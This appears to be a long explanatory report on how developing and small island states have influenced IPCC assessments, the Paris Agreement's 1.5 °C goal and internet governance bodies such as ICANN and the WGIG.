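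The IPCC's chapter on Asia, which had Indian scientists among its lead authors, wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, citing a report by the campaign group WWF. In 2009, India's environment ministry published a paper by V. K. Raina, a retired government geologist, that found no sign of such a rapid retreat. The IPCC's chair dismissed the paper, but the IPCC withdrew the claim two months later, in January 2010, and then tightened its rules on unpublished sources. India could contest the date because it had its own glaciologists and decades of field records. Nepal and Bhutan, which would lose the same glaciers, had far less expertise and data to check it with.

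### Whose emissions count? The 1991 challenge

In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, ranked countries by their contribution to global warming. Brazil, China and India came in the top five. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi attacked the ranking in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). Their main objection was to how the institute had divided the Earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Oceans and forests absorb much of what people emit, and the institute had credited countries with this absorption in proportion to their emissions, so the biggest polluters got the biggest allowance. Agarwal and Narain argued that every person on Earth had an equal claim to that capacity.

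An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Country A has 100 million people and emits 90 units of gas. Country B has 900 million people and emits 60 units. Oceans and forests absorb half of the total, or 75 units.

| Method | A's net emissions | B's net emissions | B's share of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in proportion to emissions | 45 | 30 | 40% |
| Equal credit per person | 82.5 | 0, with 7.5 units to spare | none |

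Both rows use the same measurements. Both methods also rest on a judgement about who owns a shared resource, so it would be a mistake to call the first scientific and the second political. Critics of the per-person method can fairly reply that it rewards population growth and that the atmosphere warms by the same amount whoever emits. Agarwal and Narain also objected to treating methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field like carbon dioxide from a rich family's car.

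Agarwal and Narain were not part of the IPCC, and neither was the report they criticised. But their distinction spread into climate diplomacy and then into the assessments. The preamble to the 1992 climate convention notes that emissions per person in developing countries are still relatively low. In the sixth assessment's mitigation summary, governments approved a figure that shows each region's emissions per person and its total emissions since 1850, alongside annual emissions. Many others had argued for such measures by then, so the change can't be credited to Agarwal and Narain alone.

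Measurements made in India had a more traceable effect. American officials had estimated that Indian rice fields released about 38 million tonnes of methane a year. Indian laboratories measured emissions across the country in 1991 and arrived at about 4 million. The IPCC cut its central estimate for all the world's rice fields from 110 million tonnes in 1990 to 60 million in 1992, as new data came in from several Asian countries. This change depended on outside scholarship and on a research system that could take field measurements, which the first argument had not required.

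### The price of a life in 1995

For the second assessment, a team led by the British economist David Pearce wrote a chapter on what climate change would cost. Two of its seven authors, Amrita Achanta and Rajendra Pachauri, worked at a research institute in Delhi, and Pachauri later chaired the IPCC. To add deaths to other damage, the team had to value them in money. Economists usually base this value on what people would pay to reduce a small risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $150 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $1.5 million to prevent one expected death. Poorer people can pay less, so the chapter's estimates were about $1.5 million for a death in a rich country and roughly a tenth of that for one in a poor country.

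Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, publicised the numbers. India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments in 1995 to reject them. When delegates met in Geneva that July to approve the summary, they couldn't agree on the passages about damage and had to finish in Montreal in October. The approved summary acknowledges that there is "no consensus about how to value statistical lives" or how to add them up across countries. Pearce's team refused to change the chapter, and the IPCC's rules did not allow governments to change it.

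Pearce had a reasonable case for some uses of the method. If an Indian city has to choose between safer roads and cleaner water, using American values for each life saved would push it to spend money that its residents would rather use for other things. The argument is much weaker when one country's emissions kill people in another, because the victims' poverty reduces the bill for those who caused the harm. The chapter's numbers fed into a global total, so this objection applies to them.

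The dispute also changed the research. *The Aggregation of Climate Change Damages* (1997), by Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, who had all helped write the chapter, adjusted damage for differences in income. In the simplest version, economists multiply each country's damage by world average income and divide by that country's own income. Suppose average income is $30,000 in a rich country, $3,000 in a poor one and $10,000 in the world as a whole. A death valued at $1.5 million in the rich country becomes $500,000 (1.5 million × 10,000 ÷ 30,000), and one valued at $150,000 in the poor country also becomes $500,000 (150,000 × 10,000 ÷ 3,000). Economists still argue about how strong the adjustment should be.

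A campaigner found the problem, and the summary changed because governments had to approve it. The chapter included the valuation despite having Indian co-authors. Most diplomats could see what was wrong without knowing economics, so low-capacity states could join this dispute much more easily than an argument over a model's internal settings.

### Inequality in the sixth assessment's scenarios

*Equity Assessment of Global Mitigation Pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, first released in 2022 by Tejal Kanitkar, Akhil Mythri and T. Jayaraman, researchers in India, compares regions in more than 500 scenarios from a database the IPCC had used. The scenarios are computer projections of how the world's economy and energy use could develop while warming stays within a limit. In these projections, regions with about 60% of the world's people still have incomes below the world average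 in 2050. Poorer regions also use much less energy per person than rich ones, and many scenarios rely on the poorer regions to remove large amounts of carbon from the air.

The income finding is a weaker criticism than it sounds. Regions that start so far behind would probably still be below average in 2050 even without any climate policy, and the scenarios take their growth rates from earlier projections. The findings on energy and carbon removal are stronger criticisms because they depend directly on how the models divide the effort among regions.

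Modellers have replied that most of these models look for the cheapest places to cut emissions and leave open who should pay. A solar plant in Kenya can be part of the cheapest plan even if Germany finances it. Shonali Pachauri and colleagues separated the two questions explicitly in *Fairness Considerations in Global Mitigation Investments* (2022). They calculated how much rich regions would have to contribute under different principles of fairness and found that much more money would have to flow to poorer regions. In *Quantification of an Efficiency–Sovereignty Trade-off in Climate Policy* (2020), Nico Bauer and colleagues showed that a single worldwide carbon price requires very large transfers to spread the burden evenly, and that charging different prices in different countries reduces the transfers but raises the total cost.

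That answer explains what the models mean, but it deals less well with how governments use them. A finance ministry that reads "coal use in South Asia falls by this much" may take it as a target, without the transfer that would make it fair. That transfer may not come on time, since rich countries did not deliver the $100 billion a year in climate finance they had promised for 2020 until 2022.

The IPCC had partly conceded the point before the critique appeared. In the mitigation summary of April 2022, governments approved a statement that most of the scenarios make no explicit assumptions about global equity, and that the IPCC is neutral about the assumptions behind them. The scenarios themselves did not change. Every government was willing to accept the caveat, but the text alone doesn't show who asked for it.

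More authors from developing countries could have changed little here, because authors assess the scenarios that modelling teams submit, and most of those teams work in rich countries. The IPCC had known this for years. In the 2009 survey, more than 80% of developing countries said their experts had too small a part in preparing new scenarios, and Lee and van Ypersele recommended finding ways to include them. Outside scholars identified the problem, but changing the next set of scenarios will require modelling teams in places such as Nairobi or Dhaka, funded for several years.

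### The dispute over the seventh cycle's timetable

Governments are arguing about when the next three reports should come out. The Paris Agreement provides for a "global stocktake" of climate action every five years, and the second one ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. Countries have failed six times to agree whether all the reports should appear before then (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026). By the end of the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa, they had reduced seven proposals to four. Bomzan (2026) lists them in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia.

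| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya want more time, and Option 3 follows the Indian and Saudi submissions. Their argument is mainly about capacity, since a ministry with one climate specialist would have to review three reports almost back to back while also preparing for the UN climate talks. India argues that the schedule affects whether developing countries' scientists can take part meaningfully and whether the reports represent their work properly. Kenya says that any timetable must allow adequate representation of developing countries. At the March session in Bangkok, India added that even if the seventh cycle finished quickly, no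 report from the eighth could be ready for the third stocktake in 2033.

Other developing countries want the reports sooner. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that the Alliance of Small Island States and the group of least developed countries have pushed for all three by 2028. Antigua and Barbuda proposed the fastest schedule, with approvals in February, March and April 2028. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty", because people there need the science to save lives. These states have some of the smallest ministries in the world and would gain most from longer reviews. Yet they would rather have the findings in time to use them, as they used the 2018 special report on 1.5 °C of warming.

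The argument for speed is weaker than it was, because only the physical science report would be ready when the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, whichever of the four options is chosen. Options 1 and 4 would deliver the other two reports in time for the political talks at the end of that year, Option 2 would deliver only the one on impacts, and Option 3 would deliver neither. The argument for delay also has a weakness, because Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and gas and may welcome a stocktake with less evidence. Kenya has no such obvious motive. Several of the poorest states, including Burundi, Tanzania and Guinea, also sided with Kenya and Saudi Arabia in Bangkok, though on a question of procedure and not on the dates.

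The Bangkok session also put low-capacity states at a disadvantage for a reason unrelated to science. The timetable was not on the provisional agenda, so some governments with little money sent no one, whereas a large foreign ministry could have sent someone just in case. Only 106 of the 195 member states attended. India, China, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and others then insisted on discussing the timetable, and the plenary added it to the agenda on the first day. Antigua and Barbuda objected that many of the absent small islands would have spoken if they had known.

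The Addis Ababa session resumed by video on 1 December 2026, although Kenya had argued in March, in a discussion about briefings for delegates, that virtual meetings entrench inequity. It ended early on 4 December with a budget for 2027, which prevented work from stopping at the end of the year. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Governments put off the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027, so the authors have to keep drafting without agreed dates until then.

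## How did small island states get 1.5 °C into the Paris Agreement?

In Paris in December 2015, governments asked the IPCC for the special report on 1.5 °C of warming that it published in 2018. In the same agreement they committed to hold warming "well below" 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Small island states had campaigned for the lower figure for seven years. They had few scientists and small delegations, so they worked through an alliance, with lawyers and researchers paid mostly by others. They changed what governments discussed and what scientists studied. It is harder to say how much of that they owed to shared expertise. Emissions have not fallen nearly fast enough to meet the limit.

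### Sharing lawyers and scientists

In 1987 high waves flooded Malé, the capital of the Maldives. Two years later small states met there to discuss sea-level rise, and in 1990 island states from the Pacific, the Caribbean and the Indian Ocean founded the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which has about 40 members. For most of its history AOSIS had no charter, regular budget or secretariat, and worked out of the New York mission of whichever country held the chair.

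Members of the Alliance of Small Island States agree on a position, and one delegate presents it for all of them. They also divide up the meetings, so one country's delegate follows finance while another's follows adaptation. This removes much of the difficulty a lone diplomat has in covering parallel sessions, but only on subjects where the members agree.

The lawyers came mainly from a small London centre, the Foundation for International Environmental Law and Development. They advised the alliance from the first climate negotiations, and some joined island delegations, which let them attend meetings closed to outsiders. Charitable foundations and sympathetic governments covered most of the cost. One of these lawyers, Farhana Yamin, was still advising the Marshall Islands in Paris.

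In 2008 the alliance commissioned research from Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. *Leading from the Frontline* (Morgan, Carter and Manoa, 2024) reports that this research found 2 °C of warming would be devastating for small islands. Climate Analytics, a non-profit institute that climate scientists founded in Berlin the same year, then took on much of the work, largely with money from the German environment ministry. Its director, Bill Hare, who had earlier worked for Greenpeace, was science adviser to Saint Lucia's environment minister, James Fletcher, at the Paris talks. These advisers had views of their own, but they wanted deep emission cuts as much as the islands did, so the conflict of interest was smaller than when a ministry takes advice from a company it regulates.

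Donors were a bigger worry. Australia paid for part of the Malé conference, but by 1995 it had joined the United States in opposing binding cuts. It was also the largest member of the Pacific's main regional body, now called the Pacific Islands Forum, where island leaders agreed to compromise statements before the climate summits of 1997 and 2009. In the 2009 statement they accepted a limit of 2 °C, but four months later in Copenhagen they backed the 1.5 °C limit proposed by AOSIS, which Australia does not belong to. Morgan and his colleagues describe how Pacific governments later moved more of their climate diplomacy into groups without Australia.

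### From a draft treaty to a temperature limit

The alliance's first big success was a draft protocol it proposed in 1994. Nauru, an island of about 10,000 people, wrote the draft, which would have required industrialised countries to cut carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below 1990 levels by 2005. At the first conference of the climate convention, in 1995, most developing countries supported the islands' position, and China and India based their own proposal on the draft.

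The political scientist Carola Betzold, whose 2010 article Morgan and his colleagues cite, calls this "borrowing" power. States with little money or military strength can draw on outside sources, such as larger allies and public sympathy. She concluded that the alliance influenced the talks between 1990 and 1997 far more than one would expect from its members' resources, partly because its draft made weaker proposals politically unacceptable.

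In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, however, rich countries accepted average cuts of only 5% over 2008 to 2012. The islands hadn't invented the 20% figure either. A 1988 conference in Toronto had recommended a similar cut, and Australia had once supported one. Of the four tests of influence (questions, wording, evidence and the right to check), the islands did best on questions, because they had made binding cuts the subject of the negotiation, but others settled the numbers.

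At the UN climate talks in Poznań in December 2008, the alliance asked for a limit of 1.5 °C, and "1.5 to stay alive" became its slogan. In Copenhagen a year later, Tuvalu's envoy held up the proceedings with an emotional appeal, and more than 100 countries came to support the lower limit. But a smaller group of leaders wrote the Copenhagen Accord around 2 °C, and 141 countries signed on to it, according to Common Dreams (2015). Many supporters of 1.5 °C must therefore have accepted the higher figure.

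The leaders agreed to review the 2 °C limit in light of the concerns of small islands and least developed countries, and governments formalized this in Cancún in 2010 (Climate Analytics, *Briefing note on the report on the Structured Expert Dialogue*, 2015). The review put the comparison between 1.5 °C and 2 °C on the official agenda, with a deadline of 2015, though it looked like a small concession.

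### Two years of questions to scientists

For the review, governments set up a "structured expert dialogue", which held four sessions between June 2013 and February 2015. Its two facilitators, Andreas Fischlin of Switzerland and Zou Ji of China, described the proceedings in the UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015). More than 70 experts took part, 30 of them from the IPCC. Government delegates asked about 260 questions and received more than 330 answers.

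The sessions were easier for a low-capacity state to use than a report several thousand pages long. A delegate could ask a scientist directly what half a degree meant for a coral reef, and follow up if the answer was vague. The alliance presented its views at the opening session. Later the Caribbean Community Climate Change Centre and the Pacific's regional environment programme, which each serve many small countries, gave evidence alongside the IPCC. They and the IPCC's scientists agreed that the difference between 1.5 °C and 2 °C was significant for low-lying coasts. So the islands' own regional centres now counted as sources, although the facilitators added that nothing said in the sessions should override the IPCC's findings.

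Few researchers had studied 1.5 °C of warming, so the IPCC's experts improvised a measure of risk. They graded each major risk on a scale with steps such as "very low", "low" and "medium", and called a move from one step to the next a unit of risk. They estimated that going from 1.5 °C to 2 °C added half a unit on average. They also expected that up to half of the world's coral reefs might survive at 1.5 °C. But the lower limit would cost more, and most scenarios for reaching it involved overshooting it and then removing carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale.

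Fischlin and Zou, who facilitated the dialogue, concluded that the science on 1.5 °C was "less robust" than the science on 2 °C. They advised governments to treat 2 °C as a "defence line" that they must hold, and to aim as far below it as possible. Fletcher and Hare recall in *Why 1.5C matters* that the dialogue declared the 2 °C limit "inadequate", which is a little stronger than the facilitators' conclusion. Fischlin and Zou rejected the idea that everyone would be safe up to 2 °C, but they let governments decide whether to adopt a lower number.

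In a 2016 paper for the IPCC, Fischlin called the dialogue a new kind of link between science and policy and wrote that participants almost unanimously thought it had served its purpose. He was assessing his own process, however, and some governments plainly disliked the result. When diplomats discussed the findings in Bonn in June 2015, Saudi Arabia led the opposition, with support from China and India. Yeo (2015) reports in *Is the 1.5C global warming goal politically possible?* that Saudi Arabia and China had the words "final and factual" removed from the official description of the report, and that two weeks of talks produced two short sentences. Fischlin advised supporters of 1.5 °C not to push too hard, "because otherwise they lose it forever".

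### The agreement in Paris

The small island states kept pushing for 1.5 °C, although AOSIS recalls that many veterans of the talks thought the demand a long shot. In the second week the organisers asked Saint Lucia to help run one of the key negotiations, and Fletcher and Hare say that the French government, which chaired the conference, gave strong support. The Marshall Islands had meanwhile assembled a "High Ambition Coalition" that cut across the usual blocs and came to include the European Union and the United States.

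The final treaty text includes 1.5 °C, but as something countries pursue "efforts" towards. This is the clearest case of an islands' concept entering a text. Fletcher and Hare call the 1.5 °C wording an operational, legally binding directive, which overstates what it requires of any one country. The treaty's phrase "well below" 2 °C also appears in the facilitators' advice, where it describes a buffer zone. The match suggests that the dialogue influenced the drafting, though the phrase is common enough that negotiators could have reached it independently.

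The islands also made a concession on compensation for climate damage. In the early 1990s they had asked for a compensation fund paid for by industrialised countries. The decision that governments adopted with the Paris Agreement rules out using the agreement's article on loss and damage as a basis for liability or compensation, as the United States had insisted.

### Why 2015 and not 2009?

*1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas, 2016) argues that the goal "resulted mainly" from the expert dialogue, after a long struggle led by the alliance. Other observers credit the islands' moral standing, their coalition with richer states, or the fact that the goal required little of governments. The islands failed in Copenhagen but succeeded in Paris, so a good way to judge these explanations is to ask what changed in between.

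| | Copenhagen, 2009 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral claim | Islands that emitted little could disappear | The same |
| Countries backing 1.5 °C | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Evidence on 1.5 °C | One study for the alliance, little else | Two-year review with over 70 experts |
| Richer allies | Few, and Australia lobbied for 2 °C | European Union, United States, French hosts |
| National emission targets | Countries disputed who should have binding ones | Each country chose its own |

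Neither moral standing nor the number of supporters can by itself explain why the 1.5 °C goal failed in 2009 but succeeded in Paris. In a lecture at the Global Development Institute, the Bangladeshi climate scientist Saleemul Huq gave much of the credit to the Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of exposed countries, not all of them islands. Its campaign may well have kept those 100 countries together, but a similar number had already lost in 2009.

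That leaves three changes, all between the two summits. The Bonn meeting in June 2015 helps a little to separate their effects. By then the experts had finished and governments had agreed that each country would set its own target, but the islands still got only two sentences. By December they also had the coalition and a helpful chair. This suggests that richer allies made the final difference, but the evidence is weak because Bonn was a meeting of officials, who usually leave such decisions to ministers.

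It must also have helped that the goal required little of governments. In Paris a government could accept 1.5 °C without changing its own pledge, whereas under a treaty with binding national targets a lower limit would have meant a smaller allowance for every large emitter. By June 2015, 40 countries had submitted pledges, all with 2 °C in mind, and nobody expected them to revise these soon. Scientific American's *Has the Original U.N. Climate Goal Been Forgotten?* reported that the Harvard economist Robert Stavins complained before Paris that there was "too much talk about goals" and that the national pledges mattered more.

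But the goal wasn't easy for every country to accept. Saudi Arabia would hardly have fought over how a report was described if it had thought the 1.5 °C limit meant nothing, and Fletcher and Hare remember big emitters trying to weaken the limit until the end. Even if some countries could accept the goal because they expected to ignore it, it could still alarm a country that depends on oil exports.

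The most plausible account combines these causes. The review kept the question open for five years and gave ministers a respectable reason to accept 1.5 °C. Support from richer allies and the lack of binding national targets then made it possible for them to do so. Shared expertise mattered most between the summits, when public attention had moved elsewhere and someone had to prepare for each technical session.

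### The special report

In Paris, governments also invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the effects of 1.5 °C of warming and on ways to limit it to that level. Carl-Friedrich Schleussner of Climate Analytics and his colleagues had begun comparing the 1.5 °C and 2 °C limits in 2014, because the review had called on scientists to do so. They used 11 climate models to compare extreme weather, water supplies, crop yields, sea-level rise and coral reefs, according to Carbon Brief's *Scientists compare climate change impacts at 1.5C and 2C*. Climate Analytics was therefore both advising the islands and producing some of the evidence on their main demand. Other scientists could scrutinise the work, but a sceptical government could fairly point out the connection.

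*A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) describes how the target came out of diplomacy and the IPCC then endorsed it by writing the report. Politicians chose the question the scientists answered but not the findings, and the 2 °C limit had been a political choice too. Not all of the findings were convenient for supporters of 1.5 °C. The scientists found that tropical coral reefs would shrink by 70 to 90% at 1.5 °C, compared with more than 99% at 2 °C, and that meeting the 1.5 °C limit would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions to net zero by about 2050.

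The islands had now changed the research agenda. In *Why 1.5°C Matters*, Allen (2023) recalls leading the report's opening chapter with Pauline Dube of the University of Botswana, though most of the modelling still took place in rich countries. Influencing the research also didn't guarantee that governments would accept the findings. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the UN climate conference "welcome" the report, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier.

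### A goal without matching cuts

The Paris Agreement obliges each country to submit a pledge and pursue measures towards it, but nobody divides the global effort among countries. Warming has reached between 1.34 °C and 1.41 °C and could pass 1.5 °C before 2030, according to Columbia Law School. In *The World Has Broken the 1.5°C Promise*, the Caribbean diplomat Ronald Sanders notes that the UN Environment Programme describes the breach as widely assessed to be unavoidable, and that warming peaks at 1.8 °C even in its most optimistic scenario.

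Without the 1.5 °C goal, emissions might have been even higher. Fletcher and Hare credit it with influencing most climate targets since, including the European Union's plan to cut emissions by 90% by 2040. Some of those targets would probably exist anyway, because solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the goal.

The limit has since taken on a role in law. Twenty-seven students from Pacific islands began a campaign to take climate change to the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, and Vanuatu's government took it up, according to Carbon Brief's *What the world court's landmark opinion means for climate change*. The islands succeeded again in March 2023, when the General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires of states and what the consequences are for states whose emissions have harmed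 small islands.

The 15 judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), they acknowledged that the treaty sets "well below" 2 °C as the goal and 1.5 °C as an additional effort. But governments had resolved in Glasgow in 2021 to pursue 1.5 °C, and in Dubai in 2023 had encouraged one another to align their targets with it. The judges treated those decisions as later agreements about what the treaty means, and so called 1.5 °C the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal". They added that this reading fits the treaty's requirement to act on the best available science, for which they relied on the IPCC.

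They also limited how freely a country can choose its pledge. Together, the pledges must be capable of meeting the treaty's aims, and each government must make its best efforts to carry out its own. The islands can now cite the Court when a large emitter says that its pledge concerns no other country, which is the nearest they have come to a right to check others' claims. But to show that a pledge is too weak, someone still has to calculate that country's fair share of the effort, and a ministry in Port Vila will probably need an institute like Climate Analytics to do it. The opinion is not binding. The lawyer Lavanya Rajamani and the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj argue that passing 1.5 °C will increase states' duties, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *Lavanya Rajamani co-authors article in 'Science' journal*, but no court can force the main emitters to agree.

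Vanuatu and its allies took the opinion back to the General Assembly with a resolution, which they toned down under pressure from major emitters, according to The Jordan Times' *UN members reinforce nations' climate change obligations* (2026). The Assembly rejected two amendments, according to IISD (2026), and adopted the resolution on 20 May 2026. Islands Business' *Vanuatu's 'historic' UN climate resolution a diplomatic victory for the Pacific* reported a vote of 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, and the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those against.

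## What did developing countries gain in internet governance?

Engineers, companies and non-profit organisations make most decisions about the internet, often in meetings that anyone may join. Developing countries can't settle these matters through the UN General Assembly, where Vanuatu could take its climate case and has the same vote as Germany. They have spent about 25 years trying to influence how the internet runs. They helped write a definition of internet governance that governments still use, gained a permanent UN forum for discussing it, and set up a registry through which African network operators manage the continent's internet addresses. They have had much less effect on technical standards. Eight South American governments opposed a new domain ending and delayed it for years, but couldn't stop it.

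### Who decides what

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit organisation in California, decides which endings internet names may have, such as .org or .africa, and who may run each ending. It also gives five regional registries large blocks of the numerical addresses that identify devices on the network. Other bodies handle other parts of internet governance.

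| Body | Subject | Who decides | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Domain endings, blocks of addresses | A board that companies, engineers and users mostly choose | Advise |
| Regional registries | Addresses for network operators | Their members and open policy meetings | Take part like anyone else |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Standards for moving data | Engineers, by "rough consensus" | Send an engineer |
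| ITU | Radio frequencies, telephone standards | Member states | Vote |
| Internet Governance Forum | Any question about internet policy | Nobody, since it only holds discussions | Speak |

More than 180 governments belong to the Governmental Advisory Committee, which advises ICANN. Its advice carries the most weight when no member formally objects. Under bylaws from 2016, ICANN's board can reject advice given without objection only by a 60% vote, and must then look for a solution that both sides can accept. Any member, whether Tonga or the United States, can therefore greatly weaken a piece of advice by formally objecting to it.

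The Internet Engineering Task Force is the most open internet governance body. It has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists for free. But it did not meet in Latin America until 2016, 30 years after it began.

### Why developing countries had little effect in 2002

In 2001 a G8 task force asked how developing countries could take a fuller part in decisions about information technology. *Louder Voices* (MacLean, Souter and colleagues, 2002), a study funded by the British government, examined the ITU, the World Trade Organization and ICANN. The researchers interviewed participants in a decision-making process at each, including ICANN's March 2002 meeting in Accra. Local experts studied Brazil, India and South Africa, which had been active internationally, and Nepal, Tanzania and Zambia, which had been less active. The researchers also sent a questionnaire to ministries,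 regulators, campaign groups and academics elsewhere.

Participation was defined as engagement in the whole process, from choosing the issues to applying the results at home. By that standard, developing countries did best in the UN's development agencies and fairly well in the ITU, which had 158 of them as members. Their participation in the newer private and technical bodies was low or non-existent, though these bodies increasingly set the agenda. Openness alone had not brought poorer countries in, since ICANN was open to individuals and companies, while the WTO and the ITU let only governments take part in final decisions.

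MacLean and colleagues compared international meetings to the tip of an iceberg, because companies, markets and the regulators of the leading countries had already narrowed the choices before a subject reached a delegation. A country also needed ministries that talked to one another and people who could analyse the choices. In Tanzania, none of the interviewees was sure how the government was represented at the WTO on trade in telecommunications services. John Munsaka of the University of Zambia wrote that taking part mostly meant attending meetings about decisions others had already made.

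Weak policy-making at home drew more comment than any other obstacle. Interviewees said surprisingly little about money, and some complained that travel grants sent "the wrong people" to meetings. But the researchers interviewed many of them at or about meetings they had managed to attend, which probably made cost look less important than it was. Respondents to the written questionnaire emphasized money much more.

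The main conclusion was that countries first had to strengthen their own policy-making. The ITU had spent a decade offering information, training and funding, but the influence of developing countries had not grown to match. MacLean had headed strategic planning at the ITU for most of that decade, so he had no obvious reason to play down its achievements. Still, the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the role of equipment makers. If they settle most questions before a meeting, a better-run ministry in Lusaka can respond more sensibly to the results but cannot change them. Brazil and India had gained influence by developing their own technical industries, which takes much more than good policy-making.

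In *Partners or pawns?*, Cogburn (2005) used several research methods to study the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. He found that representatives of developing countries and campaign groups influenced the process less effectively than other participants did. He focused on the role of elites and "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share beliefs about how a problem works. Members of such a network often know one another before talks begin and agree on much of the vocabulary, so newcomers have to learn it before they can dispute it. The article appeared in the year of the Tunis meeting, probably too early to judge what that meeting would produce.

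### Forty people and a definition

Governments at the Geneva summit could not agree on who should run the internet. Several large developing countries wanted governments to have more control, while the United States wanted to keep ICANN. The governments asked the Secretary-General to set up a group, which had 40 members, as the UN's AI panel does now. Twenty-three came from developing countries, counting Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the chair, Nitin Desai of India. Only one, Joseph Sarr of Senegal, came from a least developed country. MacLean was also a member, as were the head of Latin America's address registry and the vice-chairman of ICANN's board.

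Members of the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) served in a personal capacity and met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005. The group's report (WGIG, 2005) defined internet governance as the shared principles, norms, rules, procedures and programmes "that shape the evolution and use of the Internet", which governments, companies and civil society develop and apply in their own roles. Many people had used the term to mean ICANN's work. The new definition also covered spam, cybercrime and the cost of international connections, which mattered more to many poor countries than domain names did.

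Governments adopted the definition of internet governance in Tunis and reaffirmed it 20 years later. The definition has lasted, but developing countries can claim only part of the credit. Much of the wording follows a 1983 definition of international regimes by the American political scientist Stephen Krasner. ICANN also accepted the definition as appropriate in its *Comments on the WGIG Report*. It had good reason to, because a broader definition made ICANN look less like the internet's government.

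The group's argument for a new forum drew more directly on the situation of poorer countries. Members observed that the OECD and similar bodies discussed internet policy without most developing countries, and that other global institutions covered only narrow subjects or excluded non-governmental participants. They proposed a UN-linked meeting where anyone could raise any question. Governments agreed in Tunis, and the Internet Governance Forum first met in Athens in 2006.

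The group's members disagreed about who should supervise ICANN. At the time, the American government had to authorise every change to the master list of domain endings. The group wrote that no single government should have a "pre-eminent role" and offered four models of oversight. Three would have given the leading role to a council of governments, and one would have created no new body. The United States resisted giving up its position, and governments at Tunis agreed to the forum but not to a council.

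The United States gave up its role in October 2016, on condition that no body of governments would replace it. Brazil had added to the pressure by calling a global meeting on internet governance after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. Developing countries eventually got rid of the arrangement they had objected to, but some of them did not get the replacement they had wanted.

The consultation on the group's report was much smaller than the AI Dialogue's. By mid-September 2005 the United Nations (2005) had received 50 contributions, including 13 from governments and 16 from civil society. One of the 13 was submitted on behalf of 27 European states, and Ghana wrote for the whole African region. Contributors could comment on a finished text paragraph by paragraph, and governments still had two months to negotiate. A low-capacity state could therefore do more with a page of comments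 than with a list of priorities for a meeting.

The group also published a background report that recorded whether all the members or only some of them held an opinion. The AI panel's report doesn't show this. In *Reforming Internet Governance* (2005), a collection of essays by members, Desai called the group "an experiment that worked" and cited compliments from delegates. He chaired the group, so he is not the best judge of it, but governments did take up two of its proposals within months.

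The wider summit had less effect. APC, an international network of campaign groups, asked Souter in an interview whether taking part had lastingly changed the position of developing countries in permanent bodies. He replied "Not in general" and added that taking part had been very expensive.

### What ICANN's money bought

Since 2007 ICANN has run a fellowship programme that pays for people from under-represented regions to attend its meetings. Fellows get briefings and mentors, and some have gone on to join working groups or government delegations. Attending a meeting is only a start, because ICANN's working groups can take years to write a policy, mostly through calls and documents in English. Measuring the programme's effect would require comparing fellows with applicants whom ICANN turned down, some of whom would have become involved anyway. Counting fellows or listing the successful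 ones doesn't provide that comparison.

In 2012 ICANN invited applications for new domain endings at $185,000 each and set aside $2 million to reduce the fee for applicants from poorer economies or with a public-interest purpose. That was enough to help 14 applicants, but only three applied. According to ICANN's *Applicant Support Program Update* (2013), one qualified, and ICANN paid $138,000 of its fee. It was the DotKids Foundation, based in Hong Kong, which is not a low-capacity economy.

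The scheme's rules discouraged applicants. ICANN did not let those who failed the test for support pay the full price instead. It refunded their deposit and excluded them from the whole round, and ICANN (2025) later acknowledged that they had no way to appeal. An applicant unsure of qualifying might sensibly have looked for a commercial backer. The scheme also opened only in January 2012, just as the three-month application period began.

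ICANN held its next round in 2026 and put much more effort into support. Murphy (2026) reports in *Fifty-six orgs get 85% off their gTLD fees* that the fee had risen to $227,000 and the discount was up to 85%. A commenter on his article said the actual reduction was 75%, which left about $55,000 to pay within a week of the invoice. In the table, the 2012 applications come from ICANN (2012), the approvals from ICANN (2026), and the 2026 applications from CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026), which repeats ICANN's October announcement.

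| Region | Applications, 2012 | Applications, 2026 | Approved for support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 911 | 864 | 14 |
| Europe | 675 | 506 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 303 | 218 | 30 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 24 | 11 | 1 |
| Africa | 17 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 1,930 | 1,615 | 56 |

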